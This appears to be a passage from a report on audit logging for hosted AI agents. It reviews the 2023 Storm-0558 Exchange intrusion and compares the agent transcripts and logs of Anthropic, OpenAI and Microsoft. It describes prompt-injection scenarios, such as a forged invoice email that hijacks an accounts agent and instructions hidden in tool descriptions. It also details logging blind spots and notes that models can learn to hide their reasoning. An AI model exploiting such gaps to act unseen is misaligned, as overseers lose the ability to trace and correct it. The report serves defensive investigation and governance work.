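| Azure activity log | Yes | 90 days | Users with read access to the subscription |
| Azure resource logs | No | Depends on the destination | Users with access to the destination |
| Azure Customer Lockbox requests | No | 90 days, in the activity log | Users with read access to the subscription |

### The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion

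Much of the pressure on cloud providers to supply better logs comes from an attack on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a group that investigators linked to the Chinese government, broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that examined major cyber incidents.

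The intruders had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Exchange Online lets a user in if they present a token, a kind of digital pass, with a valid signature. Anyone with the key could sign their own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for business and government mailboxes too.

The US State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. It paid for a premium licence that included a log called MailItemsAccessed, which tracks access to mailboxes. Its security staff had used the log to set up an alert for unusual access by applications, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". On 16 June the alert went off several times. It had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. The intruders had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the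 State Department alone.

Customers who bought the log would also have had to analyse it. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations did so in detail, and the State Department's rules drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access. But other victims without the log had little evidence to examine. Microsoft told the Commerce Department a week later that the department was also a victim, then switched on the premium logging. This captured only new activity, because Microsoft had not collected earlier records for customers without the licence.

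Commerce had to rely on what Microsoft chose to share. Microsoft first reported that the intruders had entered Commerce's systems on 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed that they had first gained access on 6 June. Microsoft also told Commerce that some of its findings came from internal logging that customers could not use, and it gave Commerce only part of the data it asked for. In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying Microsoft's account of earlier activity because the British victims also lacked the enhanced logs.

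Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the intruders had obtained the key, but it lacked the logs to determine how or when they stole it. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, that the key had leaked in a file saved after a system crash. It soon realised that it had not found any such file containing the key, but it did not correct the statement publicly until March 2024. The Board also heard that the intrusion may have begun before 15 May, the start date Microsoft had published, since Microsoft's standard practice was to keep logs for only 30 days.

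### The Board's recommendations and what has changed

Four of the Board's 25 recommendations deal directly with logs. The broadest, Recommendation 10, is that cloud providers agree on a minimum logging standard through a task force led by CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. All access to a customer's business data, including access by the provider, should produce logs that the customer can read at no extra charge. The provider should keep these logs for at least six months by default.

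Under Recommendation 4, providers should stop selling detailed security logs as part of a paid package. Recommendation 24 would add similar requirements to FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use. Under Recommendation 5, providers should log all access to the signing keys in their own systems and keep those logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. The Board suggests keeping some especially valuable logs for ten years or more.

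In 2023, before the Board reported, Microsoft announced that it would add the expanded logs, previously available only to premium subscribers, to the standard version of Purview Audit, its auditing product. CISA later published a guide to using them. Microsoft also extended the standard version's default retention from 90 to 180 days, in line with the six months the Board later recommended. Free logs can still be incomplete. In 2024, a fault caused Microsoft to lose more than two weeks of security logs for some customers.

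The change is much less complete at AWS and Google. AWS still leaves data events off by default and charges for them, and its free history goes back only 90 days. Recommendation 10 would make a customer's record of who accessed its data free and on by default. Google's data-access logs are also off by default for most services, and customers have to enable Access Transparency, which comes closest to the recommendation on staff access. The Board's minimum standard has therefore not become normal practice.

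FedRAMP issued new consolidated rules in June 2026. The five indicators in FedRAMP's *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026) require providers to keep a list of the events they log, store the logs in a tamper-resistant central system, and review them. The indicators do not mention free access for customers or logs of the provider's own access to customer data. Other parts of FedRAMP's rules might, so a government buyer should ask whether an approved service provides either.

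The White House has put more of the duty for logging on the agencies that use cloud services. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) directs agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The logs must help agencies establish who performed an operation and which items someone read, changed or destroyed. The memorandum covers systems that companies run on an agency's behalf, so an agency with a hosted AI agent may have to get these records from its vendor.

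CISA published technical guidance to accompany the memorandum in August 2026. CISA encourages critical infrastructure operators to use the guidance as a benchmark too, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. Private customers could reasonably borrow from it when they write their own requirements.

Progress on Recommendation 5 is harder for customers to judge because the logs it describes are inside the provider's systems. A customer may not learn that logs are missing until the provider cannot explain a breach.

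### How well cloud logs work for agents

The Board's recommendations would help a customer that uses agents. If every document an agent opened produced a free log entry, the customer could work out what information a compromised agent had accessed and check the vendor's transcript for missing steps.

But the method that exposed Storm-0558 would be less effective against a hijacked agent. The State Department's alert worked because something unusual was opening the mailboxes. In the invoice case, the accounts assistant searches the mailbox and sends an email with its normal credentials, as it does every day, so nothing in the access log looks unusual.

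Cloud logs can show that someone invoked an agent, or that the agent called another service, without showing what the agent had read or been told. Even if a customer turns on every CloudTrail data event for its Bedrock agents, the logs won't include prompts or the text of emails the agents read. The customer needs invocation logs or traces for those, and if the agent belongs to a vendor, the vendor must have kept them.

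There is a reasonable case for leaving those content logs off by default, because they hold the most sensitive fields and storing them automatically would create a new collection of data that someone could steal. The Board's standard covers records of access to data, but not when a provider should keep the content itself. The customer has to decide before an incident whether to turn these logs on because, as the Commerce Department found, turning on a log afterwards does not recover earlier events.

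## Checking what hosted agent products show their customers

A customer that builds an agent in its own cloud account can decide which logs to turn on, but the vendor of a finished agent product has already made most of those decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI let business customers export the text of many agent sessions, including much of what the agent's tools did, but the exports leave out the model's reasoning. Microsoft's audit log for Copilot contains no conversation text, so the customer has to retrieve it with a different tool.

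Vendors also often change what these records cover. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta version for those two products. By mid-November 2026, the API also covered agents in Excel, Outlook, Google Docs, Chrome and Slack. Each description below is therefore dated, and customers should check it against the current documentation before relying on it.

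### How Anthropic records an agent session

Anthropic's Compliance API lets a customer's software retrieve records from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API* (November 2026), it includes an Activity Feed, which lists events such as the creation of a chat, and separate content records, which include transcripts of agent sessions. Only customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can get the transcripts. A company with just a standalone developer account gets only the Activity Feed.

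Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* (November 2026) divides sessions by where they run. Local sessions run on an employee's machine and include Claude Code (a programming agent) in a terminal and Cowork (an agent for office tasks) in the desktop app. Remote sessions run in the cloud and include Cowork sessions that an employee starts from the web or a phone, and sessions with Claude Tag (an agent that employees call from Slack). The model runs on a server even in a local session.

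Anthropic records a local session by capturing each request that reaches the model and rebuilding the transcript from those requests, without installing anything on the employee's computer. The transcript therefore contains only what the computer sent to the model and what the model sent back. If the agent ran a script that deleted a folder, and the script's output did not report the deletion, the transcript would not show it. Investigators who need to know what happened on the computer therefore have to examine it directly.

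Capture begins when the customer enables the Compliance API, and sessions that ended before then do not appear. Anthropic keeps local transcripts for six years by default, or for the retention period the customer has set. For customers whose accounts Anthropic has configured for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, the limit is 30 days. Employees cannot shorten these periods by deleting conversations. In the Office and Google add-ins, for example, deleting a conversation removes it only from the employee's own view.

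### What the local transcripts leave out

Local transcripts never include the model's reasoning. They replace the system prompt with a marker and omit the tool definitions, the descriptions that tell the model what each tool does and how to use it. If an attacker hid an instruction in a tool's description, the transcript would not contain its wording.

Some of what the agent read is also missing. Anthropic replaces images, PDFs and other non-text content with placeholders, along with web search results and the output of the code execution tool. The search query and the code remain. If the accounts assistant received invoice 4471 as a PDF, the investigator would see only a placeholder. If the false address came from a web search, they could read the agent's query but not the results.

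By default, the interface cuts each tool input and each text entry in a tool result at 10,000 bytes, or roughly 10,000 characters of English. A long email thread can easily exceed that, and the forged address might come after the cut. The customer can request up to about one megabyte instead. The interface flags each shortened item, so the customer can find the affected entries and retrieve them again until the retention period ends.

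Several quirks in the format could mislead an investigator:

- **Who gave an instruction.** Project instruction files appear as ordinary user messages, and so can "skills", which are reusable sets of instructions. An instruction that a colleague wrote months ago in a shared file may look like something the employee typed.
- **When something happened.** All messages rebuilt from one model request share its timestamp. In Anthropic's own example, the employee's prompt, the model's reply and its first tool call all have the time 14:02:11. The order is reliable, but the exact time of a tool call is not available.
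- **When the session started.** Retention applies to each request separately. As the earliest ones expire, the recorded start time moves forward, so an old session can appear to have begun later than it did.

Anthropic labels many of the gaps and doubtful entries in local transcripts. One label marks replies that the employee's software supplied as earlier conversation but that Anthropic could not match to any output from its model. An investigator should not treat these replies as the model's words. Another label marks turns whose content is unavailable and gives a reason, such as an expired retention period or a cancelled request.

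Anthropic gives the reason "not captured" both when it has no content and when it withholds the content from customers under its data-handling policies. Because Anthropic may still have a copy, a customer investigating a serious incident should ask Anthropic whether it does.

Another marker shows where the software replaced part of the conversation, for example with a summary because the context window was filling up. The transcript then continues with the new content. But if the customer has set a finite retention period, Anthropic withholds the new content up to its last assistant message, and the withheld part may well include the summary. A customer that set the period for privacy reasons could lose the text the model was working from when it acted.

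### Sessions that the interface does not return

Missing sessions are a bigger problem than missing fields, because the customer may not realise that they ever existed. As of November 2026, Anthropic does not return these:

- Claude Code sessions in which the employee signed in with a developer's API key instead of a company account
- Claude Code sessions that use the model through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry
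- Claude Code sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud, including scheduled tasks
- local sessions under zero data retention

The "remote sessions" category contains only Cowork and Claude Tag. It excludes cloud sessions, which is easy to miss because the name suggests otherwise. Anthropic's *Query compliance activities* (November 2026) describes other possible evidence. It lists more than 640 types of event in the Activity Feed, including the creation and deletion of Claude Code sessions, and refers to separate records of network requests that pass through Claude Code's agent proxy. Those records could show which outside services an agent contacted, but not why.

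A "not found" error is also ambiguous. When a customer requests a local session by its identifier, Anthropic returns this error whether the session never existed, has expired, ran under zero data retention, or belongs to an organisation that the customer's access key does not cover. A customer that keeps its own list of session identifiers can at least rule out the possibility that the session never existed.

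### How remote sessions differ

For a fully hosted agent, whose harness and model both run in the cloud, the remote transcripts matter more than the local ones. They include prompts, responses, tool calls and tool results, with the same default truncation at 10,000 bytes, but exclude reasoning and images.

Remote transcripts also have weaker labels. Anthropic omits non-text file content from them without leaving the placeholder that appears in a local transcript. An unavailable message has a yes-or-no flag but no reason. Anthropic's sample remote transcript also lacks the local format's field for the model that wrote each response. If Anthropic had switched models between two steps, the investigator would need another way to find out.

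Remote records identify the people involved in more detail. Each session belongs to either a user or an agent. Scheduled tasks and Claude Tag sessions that start with a mention in Slack belong to an agent, and the record also names the person who started the run, if Anthropic knows who it was. Filtering remote sessions by employee excludes every agent-owned session, even those the employee started. If m.okafor had scheduled the accounts assistant to send supplier queries every Monday, a search for m.okafor's sessions would miss all of those runs. Session records also omit the scheduled task's name, so an investigator would have to recognise the task from the session's contents.

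Local transcripts last six years by default, but remote transcripts have no default retention period. If Claude started the cloud session from a chat, deleting the chat deletes the session. A Claude Tag transcript disappears when someone removes the channel from Claude Tag, deletes the channel in Slack, disconnects the workspace or uninstalls the Slack app from it. The Compliance API cannot recover a deleted session.

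A Slack administrator can therefore destroy evidence, perhaps unknowingly. Disconnecting the agent is a natural first reaction to an incident. Anthropic advises customers to export any transcript they must keep before disconnecting, and an incident plan should put the steps in that order.

### What Managed Agents events contain

Customers that build an agent on Anthropic's Managed Agents service use a separate record, the session's event list. In the June 2026 beta, the list gives each tool call's inputs and result, and whether the harness allowed the call, refused it or asked for approval. These are most of the tool-call fields an investigation needs. The list also has events for messages between agents, and Anthropic attaches a snapshot of the agent's definition to each thread, so a customer can check how a sub-agent was set up at the time.

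The "thinking" event has an identifier, a time and a type, but no text. Anthropic describes it as "a progress signal, not a content carrier". A customer can see from it that the model was reasoning at 10:14:31, but not what it was considering.

The event for context compaction, the summarising of earlier conversation, also contains little detail. An investigator can see that compaction occurred before the agent chose the address, but not what the summary kept or dropped.

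Anthropic's approval events record the answer ("allow" or "deny"), the tool call it applied to and the time, but they have no field for the person who answered. User message events have no field for the sender either. The customer's own application can identify the employee who clicked the button, so it has to record the name alongside Anthropic's event identifier. Developers who assume that Anthropic logs the name may discover the omission only when someone denies having approved a payment.

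### OpenAI's log files

OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) includes a December 2025 update that launched the Compliance Logs Platform. OpenAI writes events to a series of files, each covering a short period. It describes the files as immutable, so later events go into new files rather than changing existing ones. The platform also includes an older set of tools that return the current contents of a workspace, such as its conversations and uploaded files.

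OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) states that, as of April 2026, each file covers about ten minutes and more than 99% of events reach a file within 30 minutes. An event may arrive more than once, so the customer's software has to use the event identifiers to remove duplicates and avoid counting one email as two.

According to Elastic, a company whose software collects and searches logs, the customer has up to 30 days to download the files. An accounts department that discovers a fraudulent payment at the end of the quarter would be too late unless the customer had been downloading the logs all along. Downloads are also logged. In Elastic's examples, the audit log has an entry for a request to list log files, with the time, the network address and part of the access key, so a customer can check who has been reading its agent records.

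OpenAI's workspace agents are shared agents that can run on a schedule, use connected apps and answer requests in ChatGPT or Slack. Their log covers the start, completion or failure of each run, the agent's messages, its use of skills and memory, and its calls to connectors, which link it to outside services such as email. Elastic's list of fields (September 2026) also includes the user message that started a run in ChatGPT and a snapshot of the agent's system prompt. Customers can therefore see the standing instructions of agents their own staff created, which helps when someone has edited those instructions since an incident.

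For connector calls, the workspace agent log records the name of the action and whether it succeeded. If an agent sends an email, the recipient and wording would have to come from the application log, which records what ChatGPT sent to an app and what it received back. The two logs share a conversation identifier, but Elastic describes that field in the workspace agent log as belonging to runs in ChatGPT. A customer whose agents run in Slack or on a schedule may therefore be unable to match the entries, and should test this in advance. OpenAI also says its Compliance API provides traces for every agent run. A customer could check a sample trace to see how much of the missing detail it contains.

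It is harder to identify who asked for an action when the agent runs in Slack. OpenAI says a Slack agent generally uses a shared connection, because Slack cannot pause the run while each employee signs in. If the agent sent an email, the mail server would record the shared account as the sender. Only OpenAI's log could connect the message to the person who asked for it, and Elastic lists that person's user identifier as present "when available".

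Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a fuller log. It contains prompts, responses, tool inputs and results, and decisions to approve or refuse a tool call, but it records reasoning only as a token count. In Elastic's example entry, 600 of the 1,800 output tokens were reasoning. The documentation for OpenAI's hosted agent service for developers also mentions reasoning only as a token count.

As with Claude Code, the record depends on how the employee signed in. OpenAI's *Governance* (May 2026) states that compliance exports omit Codex use authenticated with an API key, so a compliance team relying on those exports would not see that work. A company that relies on either vendor's exports needs a rule against using personal or project API keys for this work, and preferably a technical block.

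Developer accounts follow different rules. OpenAI said in June 2026 that the audit logs for its API platform had no fixed retention period and that it did not guarantee they would remain available. Customers have to turn these logs on first, and should copy anything they may need later.

### Microsoft's audit records and the text behind them

Microsoft logs Copilot interactions automatically for organisations that have auditing turned on. Besides the user, time and place of each interaction, the fields that Microsoft lists in its February 2026 documentation cover the agent's name and version, and the model. For each file or email that Copilot opened, the entry can give its name, location and sensitivity label, what Copilot did with it, and any policy that blocked access. (In 2025, a fault allowed Copilot to read some files without recording them, which a later section covers.)

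The entry also has two fields that the other products do not document. One flags attempts to get Copilot to ignore its restrictions through a prompt. The other flags a file or email in which Microsoft detected hidden instructions. After an attack like EchoLeak, the second flag could show whether Microsoft's filter had detected the malicious email. A negative value is harder to interpret, because the filter may have scanned the email and missed the attack, or may not have scanned it.

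As in Copilot Studio, the audit entry leaves out the message text. For each message, it records only an identifier and whether the message was a prompt. For the invoice request, an investigator could learn that m.okafor used Copilot in Outlook at 10:14 and that Copilot read email msg-20881 and invoice-4471.pdf, but not what m.okafor had asked.

As of 2025, Microsoft stored the text of Copilot conversations in a hidden folder of the employee's mailbox, where an administrator with the right permissions could find it using eDiscovery, Microsoft's search tool for legal cases. The customer's retention policies determine how long the text stays there, so it can expire at a different time from the audit entries. A company that deletes Copilot messages after 30 days might still have months of audit entries for deleted conversations.

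How long the audit entries are kept depends on the licence. The standard version of Purview Audit keeps them for 180 days. As of 2025, the premium version kept records from services such as Exchange and SharePoint for a year by default, and let customers create policies to keep other records for a year too. An additional licence extended the limit to ten years. Copilot records were not kept for a year by default, so a customer with the premium licence could still lose them after 180 days if it had not created a policy to keep them longer.

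Microsoft can log employees' use of AI applications from other companies, but the customer has to turn this on and pay extra for it, based on the number of records. Microsoft keeps these records for 180 days. Agents that a customer builds in Copilot Studio count as Microsoft applications and need no extra payment.

### Other business platforms

Salesforce, Google and ServiceNow also sell agents that work inside their own platforms. As of 2025, all three could store prompts and responses where the customer's administrators could read them. Salesforce stored the records for its Agentforce agents in Data Cloud, its data-storage product, once an administrator turned on the audit feature. Google's Gemini Enterprise sent its logs to the customer's Google Cloud account, with a separate setting for including the text of prompts and responses. ServiceNow stored the steps of each agent run in tables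 in the customer's ServiceNow system.

An administrator can search these records alongside the business data the agent changed, which makes it easier to trace an action from request to effect. The drawback, as with Microsoft 365, is that one vendor supplies both the agent's log and the tool-side log.

GitHub uses another design in the software kit for Copilot, its programming assistant. In June 2026, it documented an event stream with a field for readable reasoning text and separate fields for encrypted reasoning from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The readable text may be a summary, but the design shows that a product can pass on whatever reasoning the model's vendor releases. Because this is a live stream for developers rather than an audit log, a customer that wants to keep the reasoning has to save it as it arrives.

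The table compares the products with the most detailed documentation.

| | Claude, local sessions | Claude, remote sessions | Claude Managed Agents | OpenAI Compliance Logs Platform | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of information | November 2026 | November 2026 | June 2026 | April to September 2026 | February 2026; text storage and licences, 2025 |
| Plan required | Claude Enterprise | Claude Enterprise | Developer account | ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu | Business subscription with auditing on |
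| Covered | Cowork, Claude Code, Claude Science, Office and Google add-ins, Chrome | Cowork in the cloud, Claude Tag | Agents the customer builds on the service | Workspace agents, Codex, connected apps, conversations | Microsoft's Copilots, Copilot Studio agents |
| Excluded | Claude Code with an API key or through another company's cloud; zero data retention | Claude Code cloud sessions | Sessions in Claude's own apps | Codex with an API key | Other companies' AI, unless the customer pays per record |
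| Prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Identifier only; text through eDiscovery |
| Tool inputs | Yes; 10,000 bytes by default | Yes; 10,000 bytes by default | Yes | Codex: yes. Workspace agents: action name, with inputs in the application log | No; lists files and plugins |
| Tool results | Text only; 10,000 bytes by default | Text only; 10,000 bytes by default | Yes | Codex: yes. Workspace agents: status, with outputs in the application log | No; success or failure for each file |
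| Reasoning | No | No | No; a signal without text | No; Codex gives a token count | No |
| System prompt | Marker only | Not listed | The customer's own, in the agent's definition | Workspace agents: snapshot | No |
| Retention | Six years, or the customer's own period | No default; ends when someone deletes the chat, channel or connection | Confirm with Anthropic | Up to 30 days | 180 days; longer with some licences |
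| Export | Compliance API | Compliance API | Events API | Files through the Compliance API | Search and export in Purview |

Anthropic's Enterprise customers can also download an audit log as a spreadsheet file. It covers 180 days and, according to Anthropic (September 2026), omits chat titles and contents, though some may take it for the full record. It would show that an employee created a conversation and give an identifier, which someone would have to look up elsewhere.

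### Records of access by the vendor's staff

Transcripts contain a customer's prompts, documents and sometimes its passwords. Anthropic, for example, does not mask credentials or personal data in local transcripts. Customers therefore have good reason to ask who at the vendor has read their transcripts.

Anthropic's Activity Feed has an event type for when an Anthropic employee accesses customer data "under a permitted access reason". Anthropic says its downloadable audit log also marks whether Anthropic or the customer started an export of all the organisation's data. Customers can set alerts for both kinds of event. The Activity Feed is also available to standalone developer accounts, which cannot get transcripts through the Compliance API.

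The list of workspace agent logs in OpenAI's April 2026 overview includes no event for access by OpenAI staff, so customers should ask whether another log records it. This also matters for API customers, because OpenAI keeps logs to detect abuse for up to 30 days by default, and these can contain prompts and responses. For Microsoft's products, Customer Lockbox is the main protection against staff access, with the exceptions described in the previous section.

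### Why vendors withhold reasoning and system prompts

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought and cited competitive advantage as one reason. A rival can train its own model on another model's reasoning, a technique called distillation, and copy some of that model's ability at much lower cost.

Another reason was safety. OpenAI wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs of deception, so it did not want to train the model to make its reasoning polite or compliant, and it was then unwilling to show users the unfiltered result. This argument has held up fairly well. If every customer could read the traces, the vendor would have a commercial reason to make them look better, and Baker and colleagues, discussed earlier, found that penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it.

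Anthropic has described its summaries as a way to prevent misuse. Vendors make similar arguments for keeping system prompts secret, since the prompts contain product design that competitors could copy and describe safeguards that attackers could study.

An investigation might need the traces of only one session, whereas distillation takes a very large number. The vendor would have to check that the incident was real, but it could limit the number of requests or let an investigator read the traces on its premises, as OpenAI did for the METR researchers after the Hugging Face attack. The case for leaving reasoning out of everyday exports is reasonable, but it is much weaker when an agent has caused harm and the vendor holds the only readable copy of the agent's stated reasons.

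In a description of how it runs Codex safely, OpenAI acknowledges that traditional security logs mostly show what happened and leave defenders to work out why. It therefore gives defenders the user's prompts, the approval decisions and the tool results. These records help, particularly in showing what the user intended, but they don't establish why an agent with a clear request and two addresses to choose from chose the wrong one.

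Secrecy about system prompts is harder to defend, because vendors do not apply it consistently. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat apps, and xAI published Grok's after the "white genocide" incident in 2025. A vendor that wants to keep its prompt secret could still put a version number or a hash of the prompt in each transcript. An investigator could then check whether the instructions had changed between the last normal session and the first faulty one, without seeing the wording. The marker in Anthropic's local transcripts does not allow this check.

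### The fields that remain missing

Of the fields listed earlier in this report, the products cover the basic ones best. All of them have session or conversation identifiers and record the time. Most identify the user, although Managed Agents leaves that to the customer's application. Customers can get tool inputs and results from Anthropic and, with some searching, from OpenAI.

Only some products supply the following:

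- **Agent version:** Microsoft gives a version for each interaction, OpenAI for workspace agents, and Anthropic a snapshot of the agent's definition for Managed Agents.
- **Approvals:** Managed Agents and Codex record the decision. The Managed Agents event does not name the person who made it.
- **Filter decisions:** Microsoft flags hidden instructions and attempts to bypass Copilot's restrictions.
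- **Text of the system prompt:** Customers can get the instructions that they wrote for workspace agents and Managed Agents, but not those that the vendor added.

None of these compliance records contains the model's full reasoning or has a documented field for what an approver saw on screen, and none is guaranteed to include the complete model input at each step. Elastic lists a field for the chat history that the model received, but in its example of a ChatGPT conversation the field holds only the user's latest message. To find out whether the forged email was still in the context window, an investigator would have to reconstruct the input from the earlier entries, and could not be sure of the result if the harness had summarised or trimmed any of them.

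## Settling who is responsible for each part of logging

When an entry is missing from a hosted agent's log, the fault may lie with the vendor, which may never have created the record, or with the customer, who may have left logging off or failed to collect the log. Cloud companies divide security duties between provider and customer in a shared-responsibility model. These models give logging little attention, and none of the five discussed below clearly requires a vendor to tell a customer that the log has gaps.

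### How the customer's share shrinks

AWS protects the cloud infrastructure, which it calls security "of" the cloud, and customers are responsible for what they build there, which it calls security "in" the cloud. AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies this division to agents.

The customer's share of the responsibility depends on what it rents. A company that runs its own model on rented servers is responsible for the model, the data and the application, so it also writes most of the logs. On a managed platform, the provider runs the model and the customer secures the application it builds. With finished software such as Copilot, Microsoft leaves the customer to manage how its staff use the service and secure the data they put in or get out.

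Microsoft recommends that organisations start with ready-made software because it requires the least expertise and responsibility. The provider then holds more of the records, which is a drawback for investigators.

Microsoft's general rule is that whoever performs a task has the security duties for it, although the provider may offer the customer a setting. Under this rule, the vendor would create the logs and might let the customer turn logging on or off. The products described earlier work roughly this way, but Microsoft's explanation of its responsibility model never assigns logging to anyone. It mentions monitoring only in a list of general controls for protecting the use of AI.

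The division is easier to apply to ordinary cloud services. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security standards, providers typically log the underlying network and systems. A customer running a website on rented servers can log the website itself.

### Why agents fit the model badly

The vendor and the customer both contribute to each action a hosted agent takes. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) includes both software and operational configuration in the harness. The vendor writes the software, but the customer often supplies much of the configuration, such as the agent's instructions, the tools it may use and the mailboxes it may open. Anthropic also points out that a well-trained model can still be exploited through a tool with too many permissions.

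In the invoice case, the vendor supplied the harness, and the customer supplied the permissions and the mailbox. Each company could truthfully say that the mistake depended on something the other had supplied.

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) covers this problem in more detail than the cloud companies do. It was published by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, and it assigns responsibility for each type of prompt. In finished software, the customer is responsible for what its employees type, and the application's developer is responsible for the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the prompts that plan the work and call tools. On a managed platform, the customer takes over the system prompt and shares responsibility for retrieved documents.

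If the accounts assistant were a finished product, the forged email would therefore be the developer's responsibility, even though it arrived in the customer's mailbox. This makes sense for filtering, because the developer controls what passes from the mailbox to the model. It works less well for evidence, because an investigator may need to compare the original email, which the customer holds, with the version the model read, which the developer holds.

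CoSAI also shifts accountability according to an agent's independence, which it rates from L0 to L5. At L2, where a person approves the agent's plans, the application's developer is accountable for the agent's behaviour and must build the approval process. At L4, where people handle only exceptions, the agent platform's supplier shares that accountability. The accounts assistant would be at about L2 if m.okafor approved each email, and at about L4 if it ran unattended every Monday.

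CoSAI also expects more evidence at higher levels, from standard application logs at the lowest to comprehensive action logs and records of messages between agents at the highest. An employee who puts an existing agent on a schedule may change who is accountable for it and how much logging it needs, without anyone reviewing either change.

### Who has which duty

Someone has to create the log, turn it on, deliver it, protect it, keep it, review it and report any gaps. *Shared responsibilities*, from the cloud and content-delivery company Akamai, is unusually explicit about several of these duties. Akamai commits to creating an audit log entry for every relevant change, linking each action to a specific user and protecting the entry until it reaches the customer's chosen destination. The customer must then protect the entry and control who can read it.

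The customer must also keep the destination available, stay within its storage limits and pay the storage bill. If an unpaid bill stops delivery, the gap in the logs is the customer's fault. Akamai's page covers changes to a customer's account rather than the work of agents, but other vendors could easily adopt the same handover point.

The Cloud Security Alliance's broader AI Controls Matrix distributes 247 control objectives among cloud providers, model providers, application providers, customers and "orchestrated service providers", which supply the layer that connects models to a business's systems. Sixteen of the controls concern logging, compared with 13 in the Alliance's matrix for ordinary cloud services.

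The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) can help a customer decide what to ask for. Under the guidelines, an auditor checks that the customer can access its own logs, influence which events are logged and request longer retention. The auditor also checks that the customer's clocks agree with the provider's and that the customer reviews the scope of its logging every year.

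Other checks make little sense for a customer. In one, the auditor verifies physical access controls at the data centres that host the application, which a customer of a hosted agent cannot normally inspect. In another, alerts about monitoring failures go to "customer success managers", who work for vendors. A customer can turn these checks into questions for the vendor.

CoSAI's principle is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, but its framework does not follow this for logs. For finished software, the framework marks four of its five layers as "shared" on the customer's side. It lists what an agent's records should contain, including tool calls with their inputs, human overrides and attempts to exceed set limits, but does not assign anyone to produce these records. A separate table puts them in a layer with two accountable parties, the application's developer and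 the agent provider.

The table below compares the assignments. It leaves out Microsoft's model, which assigns none of the seven duties. CoSAI noted in May 2026 that AWS had not published a shared-responsibility model for AI, so the AWS column is based on how its logging services work.

| Duty | AWS | Akamai | Cloud Security Alliance, customer guidelines | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create the record | AWS for calls to its services; the customer for its own agent's code | Akamai | The customer checks that adequate records exist | Developer and agent provider; no single owner |
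| Turn it on | The customer, for most agent activity | The customer sets the destination | The customer helps to define the scope | **Not assigned** |
| Deliver it | AWS, to storage the customer chooses | Akamai; the customer keeps the destination available | The customer checks that logs reach its security system | **Not assigned** |
| Protect it | AWS for the infrastructure; the customer for access | Akamai until delivery, then the customer | The customer, for logs it receives or creates | General security duties only |
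| Keep it | The customer, beyond the default period | The customer, after delivery | The customer; it can ask the provider for longer | The customer sets the policy; the platform provider supplies the controls |
| Review it | The customer | **Not assigned** | The customer | The customer monitors tool use |
| Report gaps | **Not assigned** | **Not assigned** | Notice goes to "the accountable party"; no company named | **Not assigned**; the platform provider reports incidents in general |

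Reporting gaps in the logs is the duty that most needs to be assigned. The Alliance's control on monitoring failures requires immediate notice, but the customer guidelines do not make the vendor responsible for notifying the customer. If a vendor's logging software fails for two weeks and nobody tells the customer, the customer's staff could easily assume that the agent did nothing during that time.

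Akamai's handover point would suit a hosted agent well. The vendor would create, deliver and protect each entry until the customer's storage confirmed receipt, and the customer would turn the logs on, keep them and review them. Both would have to report gaps, because the vendor knows when its logging software has failed and the customer can see when entries stop arriving. CoSAI leaves the consequences of a failure to law and contracts, so a customer that wants this division will need the vendor to agree to it in writing.

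### One agent from three companies

The models become harder to apply when the vendor has suppliers of its own. Suppose a software company sells the accounts assistant as a finished product. It writes the harness, uses another company's model and runs the service on a third company's cloud. If it instead bought the harness from a fourth company, that company would probably be an orchestrated service provider under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026).

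After the email to the fraudster, the customer would have to put its questions to different companies:

| Question | Who can best answer it | Possible obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| What did the employee ask for? | The software company | It may not have stored the prompt |
| Did someone else use the employee's account? | The customer, if staff sign in through its own system | The customer may not have collected its sign-in logs |
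| Was the forged email in the model's input? | The software company | The harness may have logged only the file's name |
| Which model version responded? | The model company | The software company may know only a general model name |
| Did a filter check the email? | Whichever company ran the filter | All three suppliers may run filters |
| What reasoning did the model produce? | The model company | The software company may have only a summary or an encrypted copy |
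| Did the cloud company's staff open the stored data? | The cloud company | Its access log goes to the software company's account |
| Did the message leave, and to whom? | The customer, if it runs the mail server | The entry may look like one for an email sent by hand |

The customer's requests to the other two companies normally go through the software company. The model company may have deleted its copy of the prompt within weeks, or never stored one if the software company chose zero data retention. In either case, the software company's log is the only record of the model's input. The software company has the most to lose if that log shows its harness caused the mistake.

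AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* describes software companies that serve many customers from the same infrastructure. If their logs mix customers' prompts, these companies have a good reason not to hand over the raw files. A software company can avoid this problem by tagging each model call with the customer and session, and by storing the identifier that the model company returns for the call. A buyer should ask about both before signing, because nobody can reliably add the tags afterwards.

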